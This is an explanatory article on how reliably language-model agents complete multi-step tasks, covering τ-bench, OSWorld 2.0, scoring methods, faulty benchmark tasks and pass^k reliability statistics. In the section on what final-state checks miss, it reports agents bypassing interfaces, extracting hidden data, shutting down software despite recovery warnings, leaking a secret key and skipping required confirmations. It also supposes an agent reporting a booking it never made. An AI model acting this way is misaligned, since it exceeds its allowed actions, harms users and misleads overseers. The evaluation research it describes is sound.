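# How reliably language-model agents complete multi-step tasks, compared with how well they understand requests

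## Understanding a request and carrying it out

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that acts over several steps through tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a database. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions about flights, an agent with access to an airline's reservation system can change a flight. Users often state an agent's goal in ordinary language, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and the agent then works towards it with little human help. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes uncertainty about the outcomes along the way. The request rarely contains everything the agent needs to know, because some relevant facts turn up only partway through the work.

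Doing a multi-step task well requires both understanding the request and executing it. Understanding means identifying what the request asks for, including conditions the person left unstated. Execution means carrying out the steps that bring it about. One can succeed while the other fails, as when a travel clerk takes down an order correctly but books the wrong day. An agent's "understanding" here means what it gets right on a test separate from the action itself, such as a question about what the customer wants. The term does not imply inner experience.

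### From the words to the booking

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's agent: "Move my Thursday flight to the cheapest one on Friday, unless it costs more than 50 dollars extra." She paid 180 dollars for an economy ticket on a route with one stop, and she has one checked bag. The request and fares are made up, but the airline's rules come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents that includes a fictional airline. Under those rules, an ordinary member gets one free checked bag in economy and none in basic economy, and each extra bag costs 50 dollars. The airline has three flights with seats left on Friday.

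| Friday flight | Cabin | Fare | Fee for her bag | Extra over Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:10, direct | Basic economy | $195 | $50 | $65 |
| 13:40, one stop | Economy | $220 | none | $40 |
| 18:00, direct | Economy | $260 | none | $80 |

She almost certainly wants the 13:40. To book it, the agent must first work out which reservation "my Thursday flight" refers to, which Friday she means, and what "extra" is measured against. She leaves much of the goal unstated, including that she wants the same route, that her bag comes along, and that she keeps her Thursday seat if no flight qualifies. If the agent misunderstood the 50 dollars as a limit on the new fare rather than on the difference, it would find no qualifying flight and leave her on the Thursday one, which is the wrong result even if it carried out every later step perfectly.

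The agent then plans the task, either writing out the full plan first or working it out one step at a time. In a sensible plan, it fetches the reservation, reads the rules for changing it, searches Friday's flights, prices each of them with the bag, asks the customer to confirm, makes the change and reports back. An agent with a poor plan cancels the Thursday flight before searching, so the customer has no seat if nothing on Friday qualifies. This counts as failed execution even if the agent understood exactly what she wanted, because the damage comes from the steps and their order.

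The model cannot reach the reservation system directly. It outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names an operation and its inputs, such as a flight search with two airports and a date. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its tools, runs the operations it requests and passes back the results. Many writers call this software scaffolding, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A failure may therefore be the harness's fault rather than the model's. For example, if the harness cut off long search results, even the best model might never see the 13:40 flight.

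Agents can make small errors in tool calls. An agent may pick the right operation but get one character of the reservation number wrong. The fictional airline also has separate tools for finding direct and one-stop flights, and an agent that searches only for direct flights will see extra costs of 65 and 80 dollars and conclude that nothing qualifies. The software doesn't catch every error, because Yao and colleagues built only some of the airline's rules into the tools as automatic checks and left the agent to apply the others. For example, the agent has to enter the number of bags to charge for, and if it enters zero, the software doesn't check that number against the baggage allowance before making the booking.

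A tool returns an observation, which is text the model uses to choose its next step. One booking may take a dozen cycles of call and observation. If a search times out, the agent can mistake the error message for proof that there are no flights on Friday. It can copy a fare from the wrong row. It can also find the right fares but compare them without applying the 50-dollar limit, which was stated many messages earlier. These are failures of execution, but an observation can also raise a new question about what the request means. The request doesn't mention a bag, and whether a baggage fee belongs in "extra" matters only once the agent has both the reservation and the fare list.

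The fictional airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit yes before making it. Suppose the agent asks, the customer agrees and the change goes through. Success then depends on the final state, meaning what the reservation system contains when the agent stops. It should hold one reservation for the 13:40 on Friday, with her bag and a charge of 40 dollars, and her Thursday seat should be free again. An agent that books the new flight without releasing the old one leaves her booked on both.

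Last, the agent reports to the customer. The report can be wrong even when the booking is right, for instance if it quotes an extra charge of 15 dollars instead of 40. It is worse if the agent reports a booking that it hasn't made. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and observations in one attempt. End-to-end success means that the agent finishes the whole task correctly, judged by the final result rather than the separate steps. An agent that handles every step properly except the last, where it writes the change to someone else's reservation, has failed end to end. Scoring the final result fairly is harder than it sounds. Success can also mean changing nothing. If her ticket had been in basic economy, which this airline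 does not allow anyone to move to another flight, the agent should have told her so and perhaps offered something else.

### Misunderstanding or failed execution

People who study human error made a similar distinction long before there were agents. James Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* separates slips and lapses, in which the actions do not go as planned, from mistakes, in which the actions go as planned but the plan is inadequate. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the HSE, gives pressing the wrong button as an example of a slip and forgetting a step as an example of a lapse. A mistake is doing the wrong thing while believing it is right. The wrong character in the reservation number looks like a slip, the neglected limit like a lapse, and the misread 50 dollars like a mistake.

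Reason, however, counts a bad plan as a mistake even if the goal behind it was right, so he would call cancelling first and searching later a mistake. Under the definitions above it is failed execution, because the agent had identified what the customer wanted. A deeper difference is that Reason's scheme starts from the person's intention, and one can ask a person what they meant to do. An agent's stated plan is more text from the same model, and it may not match the next tool call.

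The most troublesome case is the one in which the agent books the 07:10. That flight has the lowest fare, 15 dollars more than she paid, but the 50-dollar bag fee brings the difference to 65 and breaks her limit. The agent may have taken "costs extra" to mean only the difference in fares, which would be a misunderstanding, though not a stupid one. Or it may have understood that the fee counted but never looked up the baggage rules, or looked them up and left the fee out of the sum, which would be failed execution. The booking in the database is identical in every version, so it can't show whether the agent misunderstood her or failed to do what it had understood. HSE warns of the same difficulty with people, since the same error may result from a slip or from a mistake and is hard to put in a single category.

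One could ask the agent, in a separate test, whether a baggage fee counts towards her limit. If it consistently answers no, misunderstanding is the more likely explanation. A yes is harder to interpret because the question mentions the fee and the original request did not, so the agent may apply the rule when someone points to it but overlook it otherwise. Whether that counts as understanding depends on how much help the test gives, and I doubt that any definition removes the problem entirely. Her sentence was also loose. Someone could even read it as an instruction to find the lowest fare, add the fee and, since the total exceeds the limit, stay on Thursday. An agent could ask her what she meant, though when it should ask is a separate question.

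### Capability and reliability

Say the agent gets her onto the 13:40. That shows capability, meaning that it can do the task. Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds across repeated attempts and small changes in conditions, such as when another customer makes the same request tomorrow. The two differ because a language model usually draws each piece of its text from a range of likely continuations, so the same request can lead to a different search, order of steps and booking. Anthropic distinguishes between testing "Can we do this at all?" and testing "Can we still do this reliably?"

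Reliability is also distinct from the average success rate. Imagine two agents that each complete 70 out of 100 flight changes. The first always fails on the 30 that involve a baggage fee, and only on those. The second fails on a different 30 each time the set is repeated. The airline can send customers with bags to its staff and let the first agent handle everyone else, but it can't divide the work this way with the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one highly reliable within its range. In *New Paper*, a post for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan start with the example of coworkers, whom nobody calls reliable if they get something right today and the same thing wrong tomorrow. Their definition of reliability is broader than the one above, since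 it also covers whether an agent signals its doubts and how bad its errors are.

Engineers have an older definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition does not transfer directly to agents, partly because "failure" is ambiguous. An agent may reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route, for example by moving the customer to the 13:40 without asking her first. It may also reach an outcome that looks acceptable but violates an implicit condition, like the 07:10 with its unpaid-for bag.

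An agent's understanding of a request, like its execution, can vary from one attempt to the next. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two customers who want the same booking. The agent books correctly for the one who writes "Friday morning" but searches the wrong date for the one who writes "Friday AM".

### Why a correct paraphrase proves little

Before letting the agent act, the airline might ask it to restate the request. The agent replies that the customer wants to travel on Friday instead of Thursday, on the cheapest flight, provided that the extra cost is no more than 50 dollars. This is correct, but it fits all three endings (the 07:10, the 13:40 and no change) because it repeats the ambiguous word without resolving it. The agent can also restate the request before looking up the facts that decide the matter, such as the bag, the cabin and the one-stop flights. Unlike a wrong tool call,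 which can lose the customer her seat, a wrong restatement does not change the reservation.

A correct paraphrase of a request is evidence that an agent will complete the task only to the extent that it precedes success more often than failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent completes 60 percent of multi-step tasks and paraphrases the request correctly before 95 percent of its successes and 90 percent of its failures. The odds of success start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A correct paraphrase multiplies them by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the chance of success from 60 percent to about 61 percent. A wrong paraphrase multiplies them by 0.05/0.10, or one half, which lowers the chance to about 43 percent. With these figures, checking the paraphrase helps identify some attempts that are likely to fail, but a correct one adds almost no evidence that the agent will succeed.

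If most failures began with a misreading, a correct paraphrase would be a much better sign that the agent will succeed, and asking for one would be an easy and effective safeguard. The value of a paraphrase therefore depends on how large the gap is between what agents understand and what they carry out. The outcome alone doesn't reveal this, because an agent can make the same wrong booking whether it misunderstood the request or understood it and failed to carry it out. Estimating the gap requires at least two measurements of the same agent on the same request, one of what it identifies as the goal and one of what it leaves in the database.

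## Checking whether the task was done

In an end-to-end test, testers put the agent in a simulated environment, let it act, and check the state it leaves the environment in. Because the environment is simulated, the agent's mistakes don't affect real customers, and testers can reset it after each attempt. A benchmark is a set of such tasks with a fixed scoring rule. τ-bench, the source of the fictional airline's rules, is a useful benchmark to examine because it has few parts and several later benchmarks reuse them.

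### Inside τ-bench

The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent can access it only through 13 tools, six of which can change the data. The agent also receives a document with the airline's rules. Yao and colleagues wrote 50 tasks for the airline and 115 for a fictional online shop.

Each task begins with a scenario that the agent never sees. A second language model, the simulated user, reads the scenario and plays the customer. In one airline scenario, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, or to cancel and rebook if the airline won't allow the change. The agent must refuse the change because her ticket is in basic economy, but it can offer to cancel and rebook because she bought the ticket less than 24 hours ago. The agent learns what the customer wants only from the simulated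 user's messages. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. When the simulated user has finished, it sends a stop signal and the scoring starts.

A program scores each attempt without human help. The testers list in advance every database change the task requires, and the program checks whether the database the agent left matches the result of those changes. The agent may look things up in any order and word its messages as it likes, since neither affects the comparison. Some tasks also require the messages to include particular facts. In one task, a shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchanges, she wants whichever saves more, but she wants to know both savings. The agent passes only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions both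 "54.04" and "41.64". The program scores the database and the messages 0 or 1 each and multiplies the two scores, so an agent that makes the correct return but omits one figure fails the task.

An exact comparison works only if there is a single correct final database. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each scenario, read the results and rewrote the scenario until they believed no ambiguity remained. For the customer with the Thursday flight, the scenario would have to specify whether a baggage fee counts towards her 50 dollars. The agent might still fail to ask her, but she would have an answer. Real customers often haven't decided, and a test built this way can't measure how an agent handles that.

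In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks. τ²-bench (2025), a successor, added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent has to talk them through fixing their phones. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the English tasks in all three settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 87.3 percent of the airline tasks, 81.3 percent of the shop tasks and 85.1 percent of the telecom tasks. Qwen3.5-397B, a model that anyone can download, completed 86.7, 88.9 and 98.5 percent, respectively. Researchers had corrected some of the tasks since 2024, so better agents explain only part of the rise.

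### Ways to score an attempt

Suppose the agent moves the customer to the 13:40 flight but doesn't release her Thursday seat. A comparison of the whole database reveals this mistake, as well as wrong details and changes that nobody asked for. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records an airline run in which GPT-5 entered zero paid bags when the customer owed 50 dollars for one.

Some testers instead write assertions, which each check a specific fact, such as that she has a reservation on the 13:40, that it includes one bag or that the charge is 40 dollars. Assertions can still pass when there are harmless differences, such as an extra note in a comments field, but these three would also pass the double booking because none of them checks Thursday. Testers can use required messages to check what the database can't show, such as whether an agent that booked correctly then quoted the wrong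 price. But simple text matching can pass a wrong answer, since "it will be 15 dollars, not 40" contains the correct price.

A language model can also judge the agent's output against written criteria. This is often the only practical option when the output is an edited photograph or an email that has to suit the occasion. But these judges also make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave two models from different companies the same written guide and the same 150 attempts, all of which benchmarks had marked as failures. The models disagreed on 74 of the attempts, either about whether the agent had really failed or about what had gone wrong.

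Partial credit is a way of combining checks into a score, and it can change the score more than the checks themselves do. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 long tasks on a working computer desktop, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across an inbox and a bank's website. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, all applied to the final state. Programs check most of them, and model judges contribute 11.53 percent of the total score.

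*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses this benchmark, defines two overall scores. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1. The partial score is the average of these task scores, and the full-completion score is the share of tasks that score exactly 1. An agent that missed one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96 percent and a full-completion score of zero. XLANG Lab's results from June 2026 show how far apart the two scores can be.

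| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 has slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finishes far fewer tasks, so which model ranks second depends on whether they are ranked by partial credit or by tasks finished. The scores also imply that Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43 percent credit on the tasks it didn't finish. That partial work may be useful to someone who takes over the task, but an unfinished expense claim won't be paid.

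In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit. The closer comparison is Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8 percent, since its 20.6 percent counts only finished tasks. With a partial-credit score of 72.6 percent, Astra could have finished anywhere from zero to 72.6 percent of the tasks.

Even the two partial scores are hard to compare unless the test conditions match. XLANG Lab ran all 108 tasks in the June release of the benchmark, whereas *RSIAgent* reports results for only the 82 tasks in an August release that work offline. The harness also affects scores. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 percent of tasks when it could make several tool calls per step and 18.5 percent when it could make only one.

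### What the final state leaves out

A check of the final state can't show whether the agent used a forbidden method to reach it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass τ-bench without asking for the required confirmation. XLANG Lab reviewed 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface on about a third of the tasks and extracted hidden data from applications on about 14 percent. Some of these shortcuts may be harmless, but when an unexpected prompt got in its way, one agent repeatedly shut down the office software and ignored warnings about recovering documents.

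An agent may also complete the task but do damage elsewhere. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site as requested, along with a secret access key that was in one of the files. Another agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free disk space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. A check detects such side effects only if someone thought of them beforehand, and XLANG Lab wrote side-effect checks for only some of the tasks. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, also looks for mistakes in successful attempts, because a pass doesn't show that every earlier action was correct.

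Two agents with similar scores can also fail in different ways. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of τ-bench airline attempts in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer about four times as often.

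Some checks are so loose that passing them shows little about whether the agent did the task. When the right outcome is to change nothing, even an agent that crashes at the start can pass. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on some τ²-bench tasks the checker gives the same result for a correct run as for doing nothing. The same paper examines Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, using 133 variants of its reference solutions. The official tests accepted 44 of the variants, but only 15 of those had the same effect as the original. Some of the other 29 may still be acceptable solutions rather than false passes.

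A solution can also pass the tests without being what people want. SWE-bench is a benchmark of bug fixes in real software. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass.

### Right answers marked wrong

Benchmarks also record failures that are not the agent's fault. Dong and colleagues examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks of web and desktop work and found 23 of this kind (15.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.4 to 22.0). Two model judges assessed the failures, and people reviewed every case on which the judges disagreed and a sample of the rest. In 16 of the 23 cases, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. For instance, one agent was marked as failing after it correctly listed the five posts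 recommending a single book. In the other seven, the agent couldn't have succeeded. One task, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The error rate depended on the kind of check. WebArena, which grades partly by matching the text of answers, wrongly failed agents in 5 of 23 cases. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 from WorkArena, which checks particular fields in business records. Their audit covered only failures, so it can't show how many passes were wrong or whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall.

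When a benchmark task is flawed, an agent may still fail it because of its own errors. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. Of 81 failed tasks, 67 contained at least one benchmark error, but only 12 of those had no agent errors. Correcting the benchmark raised the success rate from 22.66 to 32.51 percent, a large increase but much smaller than it would have been if benchmark errors alone had caused all 67 failures.

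### Faulty tasks

About half of τ-bench's original airline tasks turned out to be faulty, despite the rewriting that went into them. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the tasks before they learned of that list and found 25 faulty ones, 20 of which are also on it. In nine of the 25, the answer key contradicts the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight have ambiguous scenarios, including one that never specifies which reservation to cancel. The other eight have faults in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changes the price but not the cabin.

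Kirgis and colleagues then recalculated the scores of 13 models without the 25 faulty tasks. The average share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Removing these tasks, which were half of the total, could at most double the average, to 41.6 percent, so the models almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row. Part of the increase comes from how Kirgis and colleagues searched for faults, since they started with tasks that nearly every agent failed. But they also checked each task by hand, and an answer key that requires a forbidden cancellation is wrong however they found it.

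Such faults limit how high agents can score. The best result on Princeton University's leaderboard for the original tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, is 56 percent, and the top agents may have had little room left to improve. Faults can also raise scores. In December 2025 the leaderboard's maintainers removed one agent's results because the worked examples in its instructions included tasks from the test.

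A faulty answer key can make a good agent look unreliable. Suppose a scenario doesn't specify which of two credit cards the customer wants to use, and the key lists one of them. If the simulated user picks a card at random and the agent charges it correctly, the program passes only half of the attempts on average. Over five attempts, this flawless agent has a 1 in 32 chance of passing every time. If the key is always wrong, the agent fails every time and looks incapable, and it also looks overconfident if it reported that it was confident. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, agents' stated confidence matched their results better, but the agents didn't consistently look steadier from one attempt to the next.

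Tasks with an unspecified card remained after the later corrections. Yano and colleagues judged about 10 percent of the airline and shop tasks in the revised benchmark invalid, meaning that no agent could solve them or that they had no single right answer. They also criticise how the benchmark averages scores. When a model returns an empty response or a malformed tool call, the software treats this as a technical fault, retries up to three times, and then drops the attempt from the average. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of its 150 airline attempts with empty responses but scored 93.3 percent, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting the dropped attempts as failures lowered its score to 28.7 percent. This correction made little difference to the scores of the strongest models.

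Programming benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's audits in 2026 reported faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened, and in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the latter, describes 39 faulty tasks that its own first audit missed and that were found only when the tests rejected reasonable solutions from strong agents. Faults on this scale may be normal in newly written tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional customers, reports that all 580 of its tasks were reviewed by hand before release and 101 had to be corrected.

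Benchmark maintainers disagree about how to repair a task whose instruction and test don't match. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes two repairs of Terminal-Bench. The AI company Z.ai rewrote instructions to state what the test checks. Terminal-Bench's own revision more often loosened the test to accept any correct solution, on the grounds that stating what the grader expects gives the agent part of the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* recommends keeping the tests and repairing the instructions, because a weaker test measures something else. *ELT-Bench-Verified* deliberately leaves some ambiguities in place to test whether agents can resolve them. The choice affects any comparison between understanding and execution, because a task tests understanding less when its instruction states a condition the agent previously had to infer.

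### When the simulated user gets it wrong

The simulated user can fail to follow its scenario. In three of the faulty airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues list, the simulated user booked a new flight that its scenario didn't call for, confused the direction of a flight, or cancelled a trip instead of asking for a compensation certificate. An agent that carries out these requests leaves the database in the wrong state.

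Yano and colleagues built a Japanese version of the benchmark and used a model as a judge to identify the cause of each failure. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, failed 63 of 342 attempts at the shop tasks. The judge attributed 36 of these failures to the simulated user, 23 to the agent and four to the test itself. The simulated user may cause fewer failures in English tests, because it follows its guidelines less closely in Japanese.

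An agent's score on the same tasks can change depending on which model simulates the user. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ²-bench with two different models as the customer. GPT-5.2 completed 92 percent of the shop tasks when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer and 69 percent when GPT-5.2 did. On the telecom tasks, DeepSeek 3.1 did better with the GPT-5.2 customer, completing 80 percent, compared with 53 percent with the Gemini customer. Scores from different simulated users are therefore hard to compare.

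### Close to the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so close to the maximum that small differences between their scores no longer reflect ability. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for example, the strongest systems fail fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. Agents can saturate a benchmark without mastering the kind of work it covers. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on a corrected version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, but finished only a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

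To examine how meaningful high scores on τ²-bench are, Keren and colleagues generated new tasks with the same tools and policies. Their method, TASTE, samples thousands of plausible sequences of tool calls, picks a varied selection, and has a language model write a customer and database records around each one. Test writers usually start with a story and then work out which tools it requires. Another model then makes the TASTE tasks harder. It may make the customer vague, or have them give wrong information or demand something the policy forbids, and it adds decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no seats left. An agent then has to complete each task, with the help of scrambled and incomplete hints, to confirm that the task is still solvable.

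The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first for the corrected τ²-bench tasks and then for the new ones. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customer in both.

| Agent | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 → 34 | 88 → 44 | 90 → 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 → 49 | 92 → 59 | 55 → 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 64 | 67 → 54 | 81 → 72 |

With GPT-5.2 as the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 82 to 56 percent on the airline tasks, from 87 to 55 percent on the shop tasks and from 94 to 61 percent on the telecom tasks. The paper's summary gives a steeper drop, from 82–94 percent to 28–61 percent, but the 28 percent is the share of airline tasks that the agent completed in all three attempts, while the 82 percent is its success rate on single attempts.

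Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation rather than a robust ability to solve tasks. Faulty tasks probably don't explain the lower scores on their new tasks, since they checked by hand all 15 that no agent solved and found every one valid. But they set out to make the tasks harder, and in a separate comparison the hardening step alone cut success rates by 36 to 55 percent, so lower scores were to be expected. The differences in how far each agent's score dropped are more informative. Gemini 3 Flash led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 21 points on the original shop tasks but trailed it by 10 on the new ones, so the original scores were a poor guide to which agent would do better with vaguer customers and a more confusing database. Keren and colleagues didn't test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores may drop less.

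## Repeating the same task to measure reliability

Testers measure reliability by giving an agent the same task several times. Results can vary so widely that a single run is misleading. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

### At least once, or every time

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k attempts succeed, also averaged over tasks. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate. As k increases, pass@k tends to rise and pass^k tends to fall.

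Researchers first used pass@k for programming, where someone can generate several solutions, test them and keep one that passes. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time a customer makes it. In their 2024 tests, GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25 percent, less than half its average success rate.

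If an agent has a fixed probability p of completing a task and its attempts are independent, the probability that k attempts all succeed is p^k. The testers don't know p, only that the agent succeeded in c of n runs. They estimate p^k by taking every possible group of k different runs and calculating the share that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate is correct on average because the k runs in any group all succeed with probability p^k.

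Suppose the agent moves the customer to the right flight in four of five runs, and the testers want to estimate pass^3. Five runs form ten groups of three, and four of those contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.4. The estimate of pass@3 from the same runs is 1, because only one run failed, so any group of three includes a success.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the simpler method of cubing the observed success rate gives estimates that are too high on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once. Here it would give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The same problem occurs with two runs. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25. If it is tested twice, squaring the success rate and counting successful pairs both give 1 when both runs succeed, which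 happens a quarter of the time, and 0 when both fail. Half the time only one run succeeds, and squaring gives 0.25 while counting pairs gives 0. On average, squaring gives 0.375, while counting pairs gives the correct 0.25.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a single task, especially when k is close to n. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, which gives an estimated pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2 percent. The paper interprets this too literally as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, that chance is about 17 percent. One more success in the ten runs would have raised the estimate to 20 percent, and two more would have raised it to 100. Averaging over many tasks smooths out these jumps.

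### Two agents with the same average

Two agents might each succeed in 80 percent of attempts. The predictable agent always completes the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest. The erratic agent has an 80 percent chance of completing any task each time it tries.

| Agent | Average success | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic | 80% | 41% | 99.8% |

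If every customer makes one request, the two agents make the same number of errors on average. The predictable agent is better for a task it will repeat without supervision, such as a weekly report, because a few trial runs show whether it can do the task. The erratic agent is better when results are easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm. If it has to write a program that passes a set of tests, it will almost always succeed within four attempts, whereas the predictable agent will always fail on a fifth of the problems. The measure should therefore suit the intended use. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming for business software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because its intended use doesn't involve repeated retries.

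Real agents fall between these extremes, but some pairs come close to the example. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each agent 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Programs checked the final state of the records.

| Model | Average success | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
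| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |

The averages for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than their margins of error, but Astra had more than twice as many tasks that it never failed. Those tasks accounted for about four-fifths of Astra's successes, compared with less than a third for Kimi-K3. Astra's average was 8 points lower than Opus 5's, but it had nearly as many tasks that it never failed. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed 89.35 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 runs but 10.93 percent in all 20.

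Other benchmarks show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In one condition of *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete requests, two models both scored 49.0 percent on pass@3, but their pass^3 scores were 25.5 and 31.3 percent.

### Taking out the randomness

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, looked for the causes of such inconsistency using 361 desktop tasks from the original OSWorld. They ran GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3 ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of the tasks and every time on about 36 percent, so its results were mixed on about 42 percent.

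Repeated runs may differ because a model chooses its text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. The output can still vary slightly, because a server processes several requests together and the grouping affects rounding in its arithmetic. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both sources of variation from three smaller models. In a further condition, they also had a model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, and the agent used that same plan in every run.

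In the table, each cell gives the average success rate followed by pass^3.

| Model | Normal randomness | Randomness removed | Randomness removed, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9%, 22.2% | 29.3%, 16.6% | 31.3%, 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6%, 12.5% | 25.9%, 18.0% | 26.2%, 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3%, 15.2% | 29.0%, 20.5% | 26.4%, 16.9% |

Removing the randomness increased the number of tasks completed in all three runs by 20 for OpenCUA and 19 for UI-TARS, but reduced it by 20 for Qwen. All three changes were statistically significant, but none of the agents became reliable. If the runs had been identical, each task would have succeeded either three times or not at all, and the two percentages in each cell would be equal. They still differ, so something else varied between runs.

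The most likely explanation is that the model's input varied. A model without randomness gives the same output only when it receives exactly the same input, and an agent's input includes screenshots of a live computer. A web page may load a second later, or a window may open in a slightly different place. The agent may then click somewhere else, which changes every later screenshot. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues didn't trace which differences mattered, so this explanation is an inference.

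An agent can also be consistently wrong. If its most likely click is the wrong one, removing randomness makes it choose that click every time, whereas with some randomness it would occasionally choose the right one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that removing randomness limits an agent's ability to adapt to small variations. That fits the Qwen result but not the improvement in the other two models.

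The fixed plans made little difference to OpenCUA, reversed Qwen's losses and erased most of UI-TARS's gains. A plan written from the first screenshot can't account for what the agent finds later, such as a missing menu item. Plans based on earlier attempts could use more information. A model compared an agent's successful and failed runs on a task, wrote advice and a plan for the next runs, and revised them after those runs. Over two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6 to 65.1 percent and Kimi K2.5's from 38.2 to 42.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell slightly from 67.3 to 66.2. These experiments started from clarified instructions, which had already made the agents more reliable. They also used the benchmark's scoring to identify successful runs, and users seldom have such a dependable way to check.

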